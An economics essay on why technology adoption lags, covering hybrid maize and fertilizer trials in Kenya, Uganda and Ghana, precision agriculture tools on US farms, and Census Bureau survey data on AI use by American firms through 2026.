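A country may adopt a technology late because nobody has adapted it to local conditions, because producers lack the other inputs needed to use it well, or because the law forbids it. Adoption rates alone don't distinguish these causes, but each leaves different evidence.

When a technology hasn't been adapted to local conditions, even good farmers with money turn it down, although it is officially available. Adoption starts soon after a suitable version appears, as it did with African rice. Evenson and Gollin estimate that each new variety takes ten years or more of work, so forecasters can often tell well in advance when this kind of delay will end by checking what breeders are testing.

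Adoption differs within a country when some farmers lack a complement such as irrigation. In much of Asia, farmers with irrigation adopted high-yield seeds early, while others under the same laws did not. Adoption rises at a normal speed and levels off once the irrigated land is planted with the new seeds, so a lack of irrigation mainly limits how far adoption goes. It rises again only if somebody pays for more wells and canals or breeds a variety that doesn't need them.

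Where one country bans a seed and its neighbor allows it, farmers use it heavily on one side of the border and hardly at all on the other, even where the soil and pests are alike. A legal ban is also the hardest delay to forecast from farm data, because a vote or a court ruling can end it within a season or extend it for decades, and the profit that farmers forgo is only one factor in the outcome.

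African maize is hard to place under any one of these headings. The share of maize area planted with modern varieties rose from 4 to 15 percent in the 1980s but reached only 17 percent by 1998, although breeders had by then produced varieties for African conditions and no law kept farmers from planting them. We cannot tell from national averages whether the remaining farmers lacked fertilizer, credit or information, or had concluded that the seed would be unprofitable on their land.

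## Hybrid maize and fertilizer in sub-Saharan Africa

Economists could not explain from national averages why African farmers planted so little modern maize, so they have since followed individual households and run experiments on their fields, many of them in Kenya. Experiment stations there found that hybrid seed and fertilizer raise maize yields by 40 to 100 percent. Kenyan farmers adopted hybrids quickly at first. *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* reports that the country's first maize hybrid spread faster than hybrids had in the American Corn Belt. According to *Filling a niche* (Bird 2020), a large majority of Kenyan farmers had adopted hybrids by the early 1990s.

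In poorer districts, many farmers never adopted hybrid seed or fertilizer, or tried them and stopped. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008), in *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, surveyed farmers in Busia, in western Kenya. Only 37 percent had ever used fertilizer, and 24 percent had used it in the past year. For hybrid seed, the figures were 36 and 17 percent. About a third of the farmers who had tried fertilizer, and half of those who had tried hybrid seed, had therefore gone without it in the past year. The usual models of diffusion assume that nobody who adopts a technology later stops using it. A survey that counts everyone who has ever tried a technology will overstate its current use. For AI, the count would include firms that tried it, saw no return and stopped.

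### Who gains from hybrid maize

Suri (2009), *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, uses data on about 1,200 households across Kenya's maize-growing areas, mainly from surveys in 1997 and 2004. The overall share planting hybrids hardly changed, but about 30 percent of households switched into or out of them between the surveys. Some 90 percent of households had planted hybrids at some time, and the average first use was 19 years earlier, so ignorance of hybrids does not explain the switching.

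Her explanation is that the gain differs greatly from farm to farm. She estimates that hybrids raised yields by about 60 percent on average, after allowing for other inputs. Farmers who planted hybrids in every survey gained a good deal, while those who switched between hybrids and other seed gained almost nothing. A small group who never planted hybrids stood to gain the most, around 150 percent.

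Those farmers lived far from shops that sold seed and fertilizer. The Kenya Seed Company supplied nearly all hybrid seed, and the price was the same throughout the country. Dealers could not charge more in remote areas to cover transport, so they had little reason to open shops there. Griliches had likewise found that American seed companies went first to the most profitable markets.

Nobody observed what the farmers who never planted hybrids would have harvested with them. Suri inferred it from a model in which the gain on farm i, measured in the logarithm of yield, is

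gainᵢ = β + φθᵢ

Here β is the average gain, and θᵢ is the part of a farm's yield with ordinary seed that also affects its gain from hybrids. If φ is negative, farms that do badly with ordinary seed gain most from switching. Suri estimated φ from the yields of farmers with different histories of hybrid use and found it was negative. The farmers who never used hybrids had the lowest yields, so their estimated gain from switching is the largest.

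The 150 percent figure is therefore an extrapolation from other farmers. A separate estimate, which uses distance to the nearest fertilizer shop to predict who plants hybrids, gives a gain of 150 to 200 percent. This estimate is valid only if distance affects yields solely through the use of these inputs, which is doubtful if remote farms also have different soil or receive different prices. The main results are much more precise when Suri leaves out two of the 22 districts, where many adults died during the period.

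Her finding about the farmers who switched is more reliable, because she compared yields on the same farms with and without hybrids. But a farmer who gained nothing would have no reason to buy the seed even once, so these farmers probably gained a little in some years, or thought they would.

A made-up district of 100 farmers shows how a high average return can coexist with sensible refusal. All amounts are in dollars per acre.

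| Farmers | Number | Value of extra maize | Price of seed and fertilizer | Cost of getting them | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a shop, land responds well | 50 | 70 | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| Near a shop, land responds poorly | 30 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Far from a shop | 20 | 100 | 40 | 70 | −10 |

If a researcher delivered the inputs to every farm, 40 dollars' worth would add an average of 68.50 dollars of maize, a return of 71 percent. But if the 100 farmers had to buy the inputs themselves, only 50 would gain. Another 30 would be indifferent and might use them in some years and not others. The remaining 20 have the land that responds best, but they would lose money because they have no shop nearby. Advice would not solve that problem, which requires a shop closer to their farms. The 30 indifferent farmers already have a shop and need better seed.

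The yield gains from new maize hybrids in Kenya shrank over time. Suri cites figures showing that one early hybrid yielded 40 percent more than the variety before it, and that the next two improved on their predecessors by 16 and 12 percent. A later one, released eight years after its predecessor, added 1 percent. In 2004 farmers planted about 70 percent of their maize plots with a hybrid from 1986. But *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* found rising adoption and yields in household surveys, so the standstill Suri describes may not have lasted.

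### Fertilizer by the teaspoon

Duflo and colleagues measured returns directly in six seasons of trials in Busia between 2000 and 2003, with farmers picked at random from lists of parents at local schools. Each farmer set aside three neighbouring plots of 30 square metres. On one, field staff helped the farmer apply fertilizer as "top dressing", which goes on when the maize is knee-high. In the first trials, a second plot received the Ministry of Agriculture's full recommended package of hybrid seed, fertilizer at planting and top dressing. The last plot got ordinary seed and no fertilizer. Later trials compared different doses.

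| Treatment | Mean rise in yield (%) | Median rise in yield (%) | Mean return over the season (%) | Median return (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon per planting hole | 28 | 9 | 5 | −28 |
| ½ teaspoon | 48 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| 1 teaspoon | 63 | 31 | −11 | −17 |
| Full official package | 91 | 49 | −39 | −49 |

The return is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the inputs, as a percentage of that cost. The treatment with the highest yield lost the most money. The first half-teaspoon of fertilizer per plant cost $40 an acre and added about $54 of maize, while the second cost another $40 and added only $18. A farmer who lost money following the official advice might well have concluded that fertilizer was unprofitable, even though half the dose would have made a profit.

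*Maize Yield and Economic Response to Integrated Organic and Nitrogen Fertilization*, a more recent trial in Mozambique, also found that the best yield and the best return came from different treatments. Poultry manure with nitrogen fertilizer gave some of the largest harvests, but manure alone gave the best return. The trial lasted one season, and a farmer would need five tonnes of manure per hectare.

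The estimated 36 percent return on half a teaspoon of fertilizer has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 69 percent. Duflo and colleagues also valued the maize at its price just before the next harvest, when maize is most expensive. That price is appropriate for the many Busia families who run out of maize and have to buy some, but a farmer who sells at harvest gets much less. A price about 27 percent lower would reduce the estimated return to zero.

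Unlike Suri, they found little sign that returns differed between farms. Location and the farmers' characteristics together explained only 8 percent of the variation. But on plots this small, a few damaged plants can change the result a lot, and that noise would hide real differences. The trials also covered one district, while Suri's households came from across the country. The two studies are therefore compatible, and Busia may be a place where the full package does badly.

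### Buying at harvest

Few farmers used fertilizer, even though half a teaspoon was profitable. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2009) reports that 79 percent of farmers said they did not have enough money, while only 9 percent said that fertilizer was unprofitable. Of the farmers who took part in the trials, 98 percent planned to use fertilizer the next season, but only 37 percent did.

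Lack of money does not fully explain why farmers didn't use fertilizer, since shops sold it by the kilogram and a farmer could have started small. That would have taken patience, though, because a farmer who began with 5 dollars' worth and reinvested everything at 36 percent a season, or 70 percent a year, would have needed four years to afford enough for an acre.

Duflo and colleagues think many farmers procrastinate. Just after the harvest, a farmer has money and intends to buy fertilizer. The walk to the market takes only about half an hour each way, but he won't need the fertilizer for months, so he puts off the trip, expecting to be just as willing later. In the meantime he spends the money on something else.

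They tested this idea with randomised offers. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, from the research organisation IPA, describes the basic version, in which a field officer visited farmers right after the harvest and sold vouchers for fertilizer at the regular price, with free delivery later in the season. The offer raised the share of farmers using fertilizer by 46 to 60 percent. If a quarter would have used it anyway, the share rose to between 37 and 40 percent. Free delivery offered later in the season had a smaller effect, even when the fertilizer was half price.

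That comparison counts against a simple version of Suri's explanation, at least in Busia. If the trip to the shop were the only obstacle, free delivery would have helped just as much later. The comparison also makes it unlikely that farmers were only responding to a visit from someone they trusted, because they received a visit in both cases.

Procrastination could explain the timing, but so could having no safe place to keep cash, or having relatives who ask for it. Before the harvest, some farmers could choose when the officer would come, and many chose a date that led them to buy early. This suggests they knew they would have trouble holding on to the money, but it doesn't show why. J-PAL, another research organisation, notes that taking part did not lead farmers to use fertilizer in later seasons. They had apparently learned nothing new about its value, and needed the offer again each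 year.

### Trial plots and ordinary fields

Critics of such findings argue that farmers get less from new inputs on their own land than researchers get in trials. The Busia trials partly avoid this problem, because farmers there looked after the plots in their usual way. Many other trials have the problem because researchers choose capable farmers, the farmers weed the trial plot more carefully than usual, or the calculations leave out crops that failed.

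*Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much these practices matter, using trials of fertilizer packages for maize and soybeans with 336 farmers in western Kenya. Villagers had nominated about half of the farmers as good candidates, and the researchers picked the rest at random. Agronomists compared how carefully each farmer tended the trial plot and a nearby field. The researchers then predicted what a typical farmer would gain with their usual soil and methods, counting failed crops as zero.

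The predicted gain for soybeans fell to a level no longer statistically different from zero, while the gain for maize stayed high. The objection is therefore serious for some crops, but it cannot explain why so many farmers in this part of Kenya grew maize without fertilizer.

Risk is a separate objection. In the Busia trials, fertilized plots earned more after costs in most cases, but in the worst 13.5 percent of outcomes the unfertilized plots did better. Overall, income varied only slightly more with fertilizer. One reason is that farmers apply top dressing after the seeds have come up, so they can keep their money if the rains fail early, which they can't do with fertilizer applied at planting.

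### Poor-quality inputs in Uganda

The field staff in Busia supplied genuine fertilizer, but the fertilizer farmers buy in shops may be worse. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (2017), Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues bought fertilizer and hybrid maize seed in Ugandan markets and tested them. The fertilizer contained 30 percent less nutrient than it should have, and less than half of the seed was authentic.

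*Low Quality, Low Returns, Low Adoption* (Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, estimated that authentic inputs would earn farmers an average return of more than 50 percent. In a policy brief that year, Bold and colleagues put the return on the products on sale at minus 12 percent. The 2017 article calls average returns low rather than negative, so the sign may depend on the method of calculation.

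Such a loss can arise even when authentic inputs are profitable. Suppose a dollar's worth of authentic inputs adds 1.50 dollars of maize, and the gain is proportional to the authentic content. A dollar spent on fertilizer with 30 percent of that content missing then adds 1.05 dollars of maize, barely covering the price. A dollar spent on seed that is half authentic adds 75 cents, a loss of 25 percent.

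Farmers cannot easily detect the fault, because a poor harvest might also come from dry weather or depleted soil. Some will reasonably conclude that hybrid seed doesn't work on their land and stop using it. Other inputs have the same problem. *Vanishing Returns*, a World Bank working paper on Uganda, cites a finding that 30 percent of herbicide samples contained less than three-quarters of the active ingredient they should have.

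Poor quality does not explain Kenya's pattern, since nearly all of Suri's households bought seed from a single official company and many still gained little. Bold and colleagues could not tell where in the supply chain quality fell. Until someone finds out, it is hard to know whether governments should inspect factories, warehouses or village shops.

### Pineapples in Ghana

Farmers in Asia had learned from their neighbours how to grow the new wheat and, to a lesser extent, the new rice. In *Learning about a New Technology*, Conley and Udry (2010) studied whether farmers in Ghana who were taking up pineapples learned from each other how much fertilizer to use. Neighbours share weather and soil, so they may change their methods together without learning from each other. Conley and Udry therefore asked each farmer whom he talked to about farming, then checked whether he moved toward the fertilizer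 use of contacts who had done better than expected for their conditions.

Farmers did move in that direction, and newer growers responded most. The same test showed no such learning for a crop that farmers already knew well. This matters for maize because most households in Suri's study had known hybrids for two decades, and only 0.3 percent of those planting traditional varieties said they were experimenting.

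Information helps more where a method is new. *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2018) tested ways to spread pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow holes that hold water. Farmers chosen to learn the method first had harvests 13 percent larger than those of similar farmers who were not chosen. Lasdun, Harou and colleagues built a text-message service for farmers to advise each other. In *Peer learning and technology adoption in a digital farmer-to-farmer network* (2025), they rank lack of information high among the barriers to adoption, particularly when farmers have to adopt several practices together.

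### Insurance or cash

Farmers who say they have no money to invest may have some that they cannot afford to lose. In *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014) tried to separate the effects of lacking cash and facing risk among farmers in northern Ghana. In the first year, they randomly gave some households cash, some free rainfall insurance, some both and some neither. In the second year, they continued the cash grants but sold the insurance at different prices.

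The insurance paid out when rainfall was poor, so it gave farmers no cash at planting time. Insured farmers still found the money to invest significantly more, and they made riskier choices. If lack of cash had been the main obstacle, insurance should have made little difference. Karlan and colleagues conclude that uninsured risk was the binding constraint.

The timing of the spending may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding in Busia that risk was not the problem. The Ghanaian farmers decided how much to spend before they knew how the season would turn out, while farmers in Busia applied the fertilizer after the crop was up. Risk should matter more for the earlier spending. The two experiments also took place under very different climates.

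*Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2019) describes a re-analysis of the Ghanaian data by Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry, who found that returns to farmers' investments depended on regional weather. An experiment conducted during two good years would make investment look safer and more profitable than it is.

Selling insurance is also harder than giving it away. If the rain gauge records enough rain while a farmer's own field stays dry, he loses both his crop and the premium and gets no payout. Farmers in Ghana were more willing to buy after they or people they knew had received a payout, partly because they did not fully trust the insurer to pay. In several other countries, few farmers bought rainfall insurance at a price that just covered the expected payouts.

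### The barriers with the strongest support

Macours (2024) recalls that twenty years ago researchers thought many profitable farm innovations were available but unused, and that farmers needed help to adopt them. Suri, Udry and colleagues (2024) have largely given up that view in *Agricultural Technology in Africa*. They find no single constraint that explains low adoption and put more weight on differences in what farmers stand to gain.

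Those differences are large enough to make their view plausible. In American corn, a farm at the 95th percentile gets about three times the yield of one at the 5th. The ratio is more than 25 in Tanzania and more than 90 in Uganda. Mistakes in reporting harvests and field sizes must account for part of that gap, but soil, rainfall and access to markets also differ greatly between farms, so a seed that is profitable on one African farm may not be on another.

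This variety also discourages anyone from developing better seed, because each version has few potential buyers, as Suri (2024) points out. Research spending per farmer in Africa is around a hundredth of the level in rich countries. Fertilizer is also expensive, because African countries import most of it.

The best-supported general explanation for why some farmers don't grow hybrid maize is that net returns differ among them. This accounts both for farmers who never adopt it and for those who give it up. The evidence is weaker for the farmers who would supposedly gain the most, because it rests on Suri's extrapolation. There is good experimental evidence that trouble saving money from harvest to planting holds farmers back in Busia, and that fear of drought does so in northern Ghana. Programmes that offer loans or training for familiar inputs usually raise adoption only modestly.

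Several barriers often affect the same farmer, so removing one may achieve little. In Kenya, the One Acre Fund provided loans, crop insurance and training and delivered inputs, and its members used more fertilizer and earned higher profits. Another Kenyan programme, DrumNet, offered a similar bundle to farmers growing vegetables for export. It raised adoption at first but collapsed after a year, when the farmers could not meet European production standards.

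## Satellite guidance and other digital tools on farms

When Kenyan farmers adopt a technology more slowly than Iowan farmers, the cause may be the technology or the place. Comparing tools within American grain farming makes it easier to separate the two. From the 1990s, American grain farm owners could buy several digital tools at about the same time, often from the same dealers and for the same fields. Some tools spread much further than others, and differences in government, credit or roads cannot explain why.

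Farmers call these tools precision agriculture, and most of them depend on satellite positioning such as GPS. The simplest is guidance, which keeps a tractor on a line parallel to its last pass. Early versions used a light bar to show the driver which way to turn. Automatic steering, on sale since the late 1990s, turns the wheel itself. A driver who overlaps each 40-foot pass by 2 feet treats about 5 percent of the field twice, and guidance removes most of that waste from the first day of use.

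Variable-rate equipment puts different amounts of fertilizer, lime, seed or pesticide on different parts of a field, and somebody has to decide the amounts. They usually start with soil samples, often one for every 2.5 acres, and a yield map. The map is made with a yield monitor, a set of sensors that records the flow of grain at each spot during harvest. It shows where the crop did badly but not why. A poor patch may lack nutrients and need more fertilizer, or its soil may be too shallow for the crop to use what it already gets. Weather can also create patterns that vanish the next year, so farmers need many years of maps, as McFadden, Njuki and Griffin (2023) warn in *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era*.

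### How far steering ran ahead

The US Department of Agriculture surveys each major crop every four to six years. McFadden and colleagues give these shares of planted acres.

| Crop and year | Guidance (%) | Yield maps (%) | Variable-rate equipment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 2016 | 58 | 44 | 37 |
| Winter wheat, 2017 | 69 | 21 | 19 |
| Soybeans, 2018 | 54 | 44 | 25 |
| Cotton, 2019 | 65 | 15 | 23 |
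| Sorghum, 2019 | 73 | 23 | 14 |

The guidance figure for winter wheat is the sum of the reported figures for each combination of tools. Guidance on corn had risen from 5 percent of acres in 2001. Nearly nine-tenths of the corn acres with variable-rate equipment also had guidance. But on 39 percent of winter wheat acres, farmers used guidance without maps, variable rates or aerial images.

For later years, the best source is an annual survey of farm suppliers by Purdue University and the trade magazine CropLife. In the *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025), dealers estimated that farmers in their areas used guidance on 74 percent of acres, variable-rate fertilizer on 43 percent and variable-rate seeding on 20 percent. Only 93 dealers took part, mostly in the Midwest, so a change of a few points means little.

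Variable-rate fertilizer seems to have passed its peak, though. Dealers' estimate of its use rose from 8 percent of acres in 2000 to 51 percent in 2021 and then fell. CropLife's *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026) reports that the estimate is still below half, and that variable-rate seeding and precision soil testing are also declining. The share of dealers offering variable-rate fertilizer dropped from 89 percent in 2020 to 78 percent in 2026, even though the survey had meanwhile stopped counting dealers who spread no fertilizer, which should have raised the figure. A logistic curve cannot describe this history because it never falls.

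Lowenberg-DeBoer and Erickson concluded in *Setting the Record Straight on Precision Agriculture Adoption* (2019) that guidance and related automation had spread as fast as any major farm technology in history. They based this on what they called an "impressionistic comparison", and the corn figures don't support it. If guidance levels off at 75 percent, as the dealers' recent estimates suggest, its growth between 2001 and 2016 implies that it takes about 17 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of that ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 percent, it would take about 20 years. Either pace is faster than that of the tractor, which took about 33 years, but slower than that of herbicide-tolerant soybeans, which took eight.

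Both kinds of tool were far more common on large farms. Among corn growers with less than 200 acres of cropland in 2016, 10 percent used guidance and 8 percent used variable-rate equipment. Among those with more than 1,725 acres, the shares were 73 and 43 percent. Guidance was therefore clearly more common than variable-rate equipment only on large farms.

The cost of guidance helps explain this. In 2018, soybean growers reported that a guidance system cost about $20,000 to replace and about $1,150 a year in fees. If a system lasts ten years, that is roughly $3,200 a year, or $10 an acre on a 310-acre farm and less than $1 an acre on a 3,430-acre farm. The averages probably include big farms with several tractors, so a small farm might pay less than $10 an acre, but it would still pay much more per acre than a large one.

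In 2019, about 12 percent of American farms used GPS in production, but those farms had 40 percent of the farm and ranch land. The gap between large and small farms was still wide in 2023, when 70 percent of large family farms that grew crops used automatic steering, compared with 52 percent of midsize farms and 9 percent of small ones, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (2024).

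### Knowledge in the machine or in the user

Agricultural economists distinguish between embodied and information-intensive technologies. An embodied technology has the knowledge needed to use it built in. Engineers have worked out how to keep a tractor straight, so the farmer only has to switch the guidance system on. An information-intensive technology supplies data, and the gain depends on what the user does with them. Hybrid corn was largely embodied, because the breeder's knowledge was in the seed. India's semi-dwarf wheat was less so, because farmers had to learn to manage it.

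*Extracting Value from Precision Agriculture Technology is Difficult* (Fiechter, 2026) applies the distinction to a group of Kansas farms. By 2022, nearly 80 percent of them used automatic guidance, while just over 20 percent used variable-rate fertilizer. This order fits the distinction, but it may also reflect how many farms can benefit from each technology. Guidance reduces the overlap between a driver's passes, which occurs on every field, while variable rates help only where the soil varies within a field. A farmer with uniform land has no use for variable rates, however easy they are to use. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans spread faster than insect-resistant corn for much the same reason.

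Services sold by dealers help separate the two explanations. A farmer can pay a dealer to sample the soil, make the map and drive the spreader, which makes variable-rate fertilizer almost an embodied technology for the farmer. The service is widely available and cheap. Dealers in the 2025 survey spread 78 percent of the fertilizer they sold, and McFadden and colleagues cite a Nebraska survey in which variable-rate spreading of dry fertilizer cost $1.52 an acre more than uniform spreading. If lack of knowledge were the only obstacle, farmers should have adopted the service about as widely as steering.

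Variable-rate fertilizer reached twice as many acres as variable-rate seeding, which farmers usually do with their own planters. That fits the knowledge explanation. But variable-rate fertilizer stalled at about half the acres, and some customers seem to doubt that it works. In 2025, 36 percent of dealers agreed that precision services cost many customers more than they gained, and 32 percent said customers lacked confidence in the recommendations.

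Those customers may be right. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer note that some fertilizer recommendations are decades old and that farming is nowhere near making full use of yield maps. A dealer can interpret a map for the farmer, but that doesn't help much when agronomists don't know the best rate for each patch.

Yield monitors are harder to classify. They produce information, but they spread like an embodied tool because manufacturers fit them to nearly all new combines. In 2023, a third of the farms that used yield monitors or maps gave as one reason that the technology came standard on their equipment. Dealers estimated in 2025 that monitors were in use on 66 percent of acres, but a farmer can own one without making yield maps. On 62 percent of the corn acres with a monitor in 2016, farmers reported using the data to check the grain's moisture. A count of yield monitors is therefore a poor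 measure of how fully farmers use the data.

### Small profits and less tiring work

Measured profits do not explain why guidance spread more widely than yield and soil maps. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates from corn farms in 2010 in which maps raised net returns by 1.8 percent, guidance by 1.5 percent and variable-rate equipment by 1.1 percent. However, the farmers who bought maps were probably those best able to use them, so others might have gained less.

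For *Farm Efficiency and Precision Agriculture Technology* (2025), Fiechter, Brewer and colleagues followed 570 Kansas farms from 2002 to 2022. They scored each farm every year by how cheaply it produced its revenue compared with the best farms, then checked whether its score rose when it used new tools. The median score was between 20 and 35 out of 100. Only two of the 17 tools and combinations clearly raised a farm's score. Guidance alone, an embodied technology, added 2.2 points, and yield monitors with grid soil sampling, an information-intensive combination, added 3.9. Because there was one of each kind, Fiechter and colleagues did not conclude that either kind works better.

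Several of the combinations without a clear gain included guidance, so the cost of the extra tools may have offset the savings from guidance. The least efficient quarter of farms gained from five combinations, and the most efficient quarter gained from none. These results are correlations, and the tools often came with new machinery, which may have caused some of the gains. Farmers first reported their use of the tools in 2015, relying on memory for years as far back as 2002. The averages also mix the first years of learning with later, more skilled use.

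Comfort seems to have mattered at least as much as money in the adoption of automatic steering. In the department's 2023 survey, 64 percent of farms that had it said they had adopted it to reduce fatigue, 50 percent to save labour time and 28 percent to spend less on inputs. Among users of variable-rate equipment, 62 percent gave input costs as a reason. Farm accounts don't record fatigue, just as they didn't record the convenience of herbicide-tolerant soybeans. Drivers also notice that they are less tired much sooner than they notice a 1 percent rise in returns.

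### Advice, data formats, broadband and repair

Of the things that make digital tools more useful to farmers, skilled advice has the strongest evidence. Farmers had yield maps for 44 percent of corn acres in 2016 but paid a consultant to make or interpret such maps for only about 7 percent. Dealers also offer help, but 51 percent of them said in 2025 that they had trouble finding employees who could deliver precision services. Dealers named this problem more often than any other in their own business.

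Dealers also profit more often from some services than from others. In 2024, 72 percent of those offering variable-rate fertilizer spreading made a profit on it, while a third of those analysing farmers' yield data lost money on that service. Spreading comes with a sale of fertilizer, but data analysis may not lead to any sale. Farmers may therefore find it easier to get help with spreading fertilizer than with interpreting their yield data.

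Incompatible data formats have long been a problem. In 2004, 35 percent of dealers called them a barrier, and 39 percent did in 2025. They matter more for mapping, which often combines data from several machines, than for steering, which needs little data beyond the machine's position. They also make it harder to pool results from many farms, and only 17 percent of dealers share data outside their own dealership.

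The evidence that broadband affects adoption is weaker for these tools. Earlier studies call poor internet access a major barrier to digital farming, but only 3 percent of farms using guidance, maps or variable-rate equipment in 2023 gave broadband as a reason for adopting them. For sensors worn by livestock, the figure was 38 percent. Only users were asked the question, so these figures leave out farmers who did not adopt the tools because of a poor connection.

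Farmers often need the manufacturer's software to diagnose a fault in a modern tractor, which has led to legal disputes over repair. Colorado passed a law in 2023 that requires manufacturers to share repair tools and information, and the Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere over its repair restrictions in January 2025. Such restrictions can make a breakdown at harvest very expensive, but automated steering spread to most acres despite them.

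### A forecast from 1997

In *Bumpy Road to Adoption of Precision Agriculture*, Lowenberg-DeBoer (1997) asked whether precision farming would spread like hybrid corn or like motor mechanisation. Hybrid corn had reached Midwestern farmers as a finished package that they could adopt or reject, while mechanisation had gone through false starts with steam before the tractor succeeded.

He thought precision farming was still at the "steam tractor stage". Farmers could not buy a complete system, most studies found the technology often failed to cover its cost, and no organisation was ready to pool the data. He expected enthusiasm to fade when corn prices fell, and thought full adoption might have to wait for complete systems and institutions to support them.

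This was a good forecast for variable-rate methods. Variable-rate fertilizer took two decades to reach half of the acres, and its share then fell. In 2025, 55 percent of dealers said pressure on farm income limited farmers' use of precision services, which was the most common answer about customers.

Lowenberg-DeBoer also suggested that expecting farmers to analyse their own data might be like expecting them to produce their own hybrid seed. He was partly right. Specialists took over much of the soil sampling and spreading, but in 2025 farmers used a data analysis service on only 31 percent of acres, down from 38 percent in 2022.

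His forecast missed the success of automatic steering because it treated precision farming as a single technology. He expected farmers to find a profitable use for GPS but did not know which. He also observed that technologies sold as a complete package usually spread most smoothly. Automatic steering fits that description well, but it had barely reached the market when he wrote.

Dealers' forecasts have been no better, even just three years ahead. In 2017, 25 percent of dealers expected to add variable-rate pesticide spraying by 2020, and in 2019, 30 percent expected to add it by 2022. Growth fell well short of both forecasts.

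### Robots, drones and chatbots in 2026

Some newer machines do work that once required farmers to collect and interpret data. A sprayer with machine vision uses cameras and trained software to find weeds and spray only those, so nobody has to map the field first. Dealers estimated that farmers used such sprayers on 2 percent of acres in 2023 and 5 percent in 2025, and use was still mostly in single digits in the 2026 survey. Guidance was also used on only 5 percent of corn acres in 2001, so low early use doesn't necessarily mean that a tool requiring so little of its user will spread slowly.

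Driverless machines are no more widely used. Use of autonomous grain carts, which carry grain away from the combine, rose from zero to 5 percent of acres between 2021 and 2022 and was still at 5 percent in 2025. Robots weeded 2 percent of acres. Robotic milking is more common, with 19 percent of large dairy farms using it in 2023. Among all farms with milking robots, 77 percent said they adopted them to save labour time.

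Crop-spraying drones are spreading faster, and farmers can hire them instead of buying them. CropLife (2026) found that half of dealers in the 2026 survey offered drone spraying, with their own crews or through a contractor. Independent drone operators were also competing for the work.

Much less is known about chatbots. The department's 2023 survey did not cover them, and the published results of CropLife's 2026 dealer survey describe dealers' own use of AI, mainly to analyse images. In the CropLife survey, 40 percent of dealers expected AI to improve agronomic recommendations and 18 percent expected it to lower their operating costs, down from 45 and 21 percent in 2024. Two years of rapid progress in AI had not made dealers more optimistic.

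Most dealers also worried that AI would miss local conditions. A chatbot can help a farmer read a yield map, but it may recommend more fertilizer for a corner of the field that floods every spring if nobody has recorded the flooding.

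## AI in firms since 2023

The longest official record of AI use in American firms excludes farms. It comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks among nonfarm businesses with employees. The Bureau draws a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses, splits it into six groups and surveys one group at a time, so each business gets the survey about once every twelve weeks. Around 10 percent responded between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. That was about 117,000 businesses, enough to keep random error small, but the results could be biased if AI users are more or less likely than others to respond.

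### Two changes of wording

In September 2023 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent at first to about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions". The new wording includes uses that a business could have left out before, such as a bakery writing its advertisements with a chatbot. The first result under the new wording was 17.3 percent.

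The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use at 17 to 20 percent from December to early May. It had risen to 24.6 percent in the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Bureau's releases kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

The Bureau then changed the wording again, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder of the old name and new examples. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether this would affect the answers. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so any effect seems to have been small.

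If the series from before and after November 2025 are joined, adoption appears to nearly double within weeks, but most of that jump came from the change in wording that month. No single multiplier can correct for it, because the jump differed between industries. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the reported rate rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. Manufacturers apparently used AI more in their offices than on the factory floor.

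It is safer to measure growth within each series. Under the old question, the share rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, an increase of 68 percent. Under the new one, it rose by 7.3 points in less than eleven months, an increase of 42 percent. Growth under the new question was therefore faster in percentage points but slower in proportional terms. Because the new question counts more kinds of use, neither comparison shows whether the underlying pace of adoption changed.

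Short dips in the data can also mislead. In the summer of 2025, the AI adoption rate among firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14 percent to 12 percent, and the investment firm Apollo presented this as a downward trend in a widely shared chart. Under the new question, the rate for firms of this size rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October.

Firms have become fairly good at predicting their use of AI six months ahead, at least in total. A July 2026 paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, compared firms' expectations with results. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 percent. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did. Farm suppliers'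 three-year forecasts for precision equipment were much less accurate. But a total can be accurate even when many individual firms guess wrong in both directions. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI also did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

### Size and industry

Larger firms use AI more. The table shows Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October 2026 and Allen's figures for how American firms and workers are distributed by firm size.

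| Employees | Share of firms (%) | Share of workers (%) | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95 | 26.6 | 21–24 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 27.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 33.5 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 40.7 |

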